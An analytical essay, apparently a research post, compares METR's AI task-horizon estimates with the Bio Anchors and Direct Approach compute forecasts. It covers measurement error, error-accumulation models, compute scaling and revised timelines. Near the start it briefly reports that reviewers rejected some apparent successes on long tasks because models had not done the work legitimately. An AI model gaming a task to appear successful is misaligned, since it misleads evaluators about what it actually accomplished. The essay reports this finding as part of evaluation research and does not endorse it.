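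These horizon estimates have wide error bars. In METR's analysis of its earlier suite of about 230 tasks, the confidence interval often extended a factor of two in each direction. If the new suite is no more precise, a horizon estimated at 40 working hours could be anywhere from 20 to 80. Dropping the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the human times for the longest tasks are guesses, because METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31. According to Metavert, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had not done the work legitimately.

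METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human completion times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

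### Why task length is neither H nor k

METR's horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, while H helps determine how much compute training takes, and k is a length of finished text. An engineer might take 12 hours to find a software bug that can be fixed with 200 tokens of code. A model that fixes it may have learned most of what it needed from next-word prediction, where H is one token. A judge would learn little about the author from so short a fix.

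METR's task length and the Direct Approach's text length also count separate pieces of work differently. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could do them in parallel. The Direct Approach's judge treats a thousand short solutions as one long text, and each solution adds evidence about who wrote them.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless connected task length with H in 2025. It argued that AI failed at long tasks because it had trained almost entirely on short ones. People usually did better when given more time on a hard task, whereas models stopped improving. The project suggested that people have practised long tasks throughout their lives, inherit the results of evolution's much longer training, and learn from fewer examples. It added in a footnote that its definition of a horizon differs somewhat from Cotra's and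 draws more on Richard Ngo's idea of comparing an AI with experts who have a fixed amount of time.

The rapid growth in task length since then fits this explanation, because developers have been training models on longer attempts. But the training attempts may not need to be as long as the final task. The same essay argues that people handle long projects by planning, remembering and dividing the work into smaller goals. A model that learned those skills on tasks lasting a day could use them on tasks lasting a month. The project therefore expected horizons to grow faster and faster, which would make task length a poor guide to H.

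### Errors that accumulate

In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why longer tasks are harder. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task. Its success rate then halves with each additional h of task length:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth. An AI system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

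The negative logarithm of the success rate grows steadily with task length, much as a judge's evidence in the Direct Approach grows on average with text length. To make a task horizon ten times longer, a developer has to cut fatal errors per minute to a tenth, just as making k ten times longer requires cutting evidence per token to a tenth.

A constant failure rate fits METR's data only roughly. At a constant rate, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, but METR's curve put it at little more than 1 hour. Part of the gap comes from METR's choice of curve, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten it. When METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon became 9 hours and the 80% horizon just over 2, much closer to Ord's ratio. METR also tried a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task,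 and it predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard curve.

However, length is not the only thing that affects whether AI can complete a task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt succeeded independently with the probability that Ord's model gives, over 90% of the tasks in this range would show mixed results after six attempts.

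The comparison with a judge fails when agents can repair their errors. An agent that runs its program and sees it crash can fix the fault and carry on. If it goes from catching 90% of its errors to 99%, its horizon becomes ten times longer, even though it makes just as many errors. A developer can train this skill with little effect on the model's loss on human text. A model might also hide its mistakes from a judge by revising its drafts, but the Direct Approach's formula can't account for this because it calculates k from the loss on each token.

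### How task length grows with compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of tasks AI can complete as a function of effective compute. From 2019 to 2025, METR's horizon and the compute used for research and training both grew at steady rates. In the model, this is possible only if the horizon is a power of effective compute.

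They tested the idea on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which the models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after they corrected for models whose balance of size and training data was inefficient. The evidence covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and the gains level off somewhat at the top of that range.

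Their other figures imply a slope of about 0.5. A seven-month doubling time makes the horizon grow 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate, and they estimate that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, so effective compute grew about 11.5-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of 3.3 by the logarithm of 11.5 gives 0.49.

The table compares this slope with the slope that would result if task length grew in proportion to H or k. The row for H assumes a fixed network size.

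| Assumption | Increase in length from ten times the compute | Compute needed for ten times the length |
|---|---|---|
| Task length follows H | 10 times | 10 times |
| Slope implied by Whitfill and colleagues | 3 times | about 100 times |
| Task length follows k, with the 2024 constants | 1.5 times | 400,000 times |
| Task length follows k, with DeepMind's constants | 1.4 times | 3 million times |

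The result lies between the two methods but doesn't test either, since neither Cotra nor Barnett and Besiroglu claimed that METR's measure would track theirs. It does rule out a simple conversion. With DeepMind's constants, doubling k would correspond to a ninefold increase in task length.

Whitfill and colleagues also predicted that slower growth in compute would delay a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. Their model deliberately excludes the possibility that AI speeds up research enough to break the link between growth in compute and growth in the horizon. If the horizon kept doubling at the most recent rate, it would grow from one work week to 167 hours, a month's work, by mid-2027.

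### Longer tasks without much lower loss

The Direct Approach depends on pretraining loss, which has tracked task length only loosely in recent data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year, while the length of tasks AI could complete doubled many times. The loss has since fallen by about 0.156 a year.

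One reason for the difference is that RL comes after pretraining and so doesn't affect pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and laboratories put more effort into RL. A forecaster who looked only at loss would have missed much of this progress.

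The recent fall in loss should have increased k, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing the entropy of the code. Suppose the loss fell by 0.12 nats per token between February and November 2026. Then k rose by about 70% if the reducible loss was 0.3 at the start, but fivefold if it was 0.15.

### What has 10^26 FLOP been enough for?

According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that many used considerably less and that the figure includes RL. Vladimir Nesov guesses in a reply that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26 FLOP but that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have been above it.

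To compare 10^26 FLOP with the two forecasts, we have to convert it to the FLOP of earlier years, when algorithms were less efficient. At threefold progress a year, the figure in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 in 2020 and 3 × 10^27 in 2023. The next table also uses Epoch AI's older estimate of 2.5-fold, Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5-fold, and a deliberately high rate of tenfold. The shortfalls are relative to Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP and the Direct Approach's central case of 10^35.

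| Algorithmic progress per year | Value in 2020 FLOP | Shortfall from Bio Anchors | Value in 2023 FLOP | Shortfall from Direct Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 × 10^28 | 1 million times | 1.6 × 10^27 | 60 million times |
| 3-fold | 7 × 10^28 | 400,000 times | 3 × 10^27 | 40 million times |
| 3.5-fold | 2 × 10^29 | 160,000 times | 4 × 10^27 | 20 million times |
| 10-fold | 10^32 | 300 times | 10^29 | 1 million times |

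These conversions are rough because many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, so their value in older FLOP depends on the size of the run (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). But even a hundredfold error would leave both central estimates far above the compute these models used.

A shorter H alone can't explain the gap with Bio Anchors. Even with H at one token, Cotra's central values require 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP, about 20 times the compute in the threefold row. So if models of this scale are close to transformative, Cotra must also have overestimated the network's size or the number of data points.

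A smaller network allows a more direct check on H. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but if one has 10^11 parameters, 10^26 FLOP could train it on about 1.7 × 10^14 tokens. By Cotra's scaling law, it would need about 10^12 data points, so the average data point could be only about 160 tokens long, or half a minute of reading. Opus 4.6, which Nesov put below 10^26 FLOP, has a task horizon of 12 hours. Unless its size is very different from 10^11 parameters, either skills from short data points carry over to long tasks or models need far fewer long data points than the scaling law implies. Cotra considered both possibilities in 2020.

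For the Direct Approach, 3 × 10^27 FLOP and a slowdown of 53 give a text length k of about 1,400 tokens, a quarter of a scientific paper. The high rate of tenfold a year raises this only to 2,500. Yet by the end of 2026 AI had proved major open conjectures in mathematics. The laboratories' figures don't show how much compute went into training the systems behind each proof, but imitating mathematicians' writing over thousands of tokens was evidently not the only way to produce the proofs, since a proof has to be correct but doesn't have to read like a person's.

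None of this refutes either method's estimate for TAI, which requires much more than proving theorems or completing well-specified software tasks. The Direct Approach's figure is an upper bound by design. Bio Anchors' figure is in effect a soft upper bound, since it assumes known methods and developers may find ones that need less compute. The mathematical results are also weak evidence about H for other work, because a proof checker can give feedback long before mathematicians would settle the question.

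### Work that is harder to check

Models do worse when success is harder to check. For its update, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also says that developers find RL hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

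Cotra's argument for long horizons predicts weakness at choosing research directions, because feedback comes late. It explains the philosophy result less well, because scoring an argument takes minutes and the difficulty is that experts may not agree on the answer. Poor judgement can therefore result from noisy rather than slow feedback, and only slow feedback lengthens H in the narrower sense that her formula uses.

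In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, struggled to pick out the most important findings and relied on their first attempts. Relying on first attempts means failing to notice and repair errors, and Ord's simple model leaves out the ability to do this.

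Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that its horizons resemble what a new hire could do without an experienced employee's knowledge of the project. If the true horizon on real work is about one fortieth of the benchmark figure, a benchmark horizon of a 40-hour work week corresponds to about one hour of real work.

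### How Cotra and others revised the forecast

Cotra leaned towards shorter horizons in her 2022 update, and by 2026 she was forecasting METR's measure directly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she recalls that her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She compares this with Opus 4.6, which reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached five. GPT-6 Astra reached a work week in November, which is at about her 80th percentile.

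In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. She estimates that AI might be making the company's researchers about ten times as productive. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her argument depends on growth in algorithmic efficiency, the part of Bio Anchors she had spent the least time on in 2020.

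The 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, which attributes the late date to that part, also tries to judge the horizon anchors using METR's results. It rules out the "seconds" anchor because models can already do tasks that take people hours. It calls a required horizon of years unlikely because companies get valuable work from employees who stay less than a year. If the right length is a few weeks to a few months, as the AI Futures Project guessed, all three anchors were wrong by at least a factor of ten.

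This mixes up task length with H. Under Cotra's short-horizon anchor, feedback over seconds may be enough to train a transformative model that can do much longer tasks. A model that learns mainly by predicting the next token and then completes a 12-hour task is therefore evidence for that anchor. The factor of ten is also measured from the medians of her bands, whose full ranges together cover every length from one second to 32 years.
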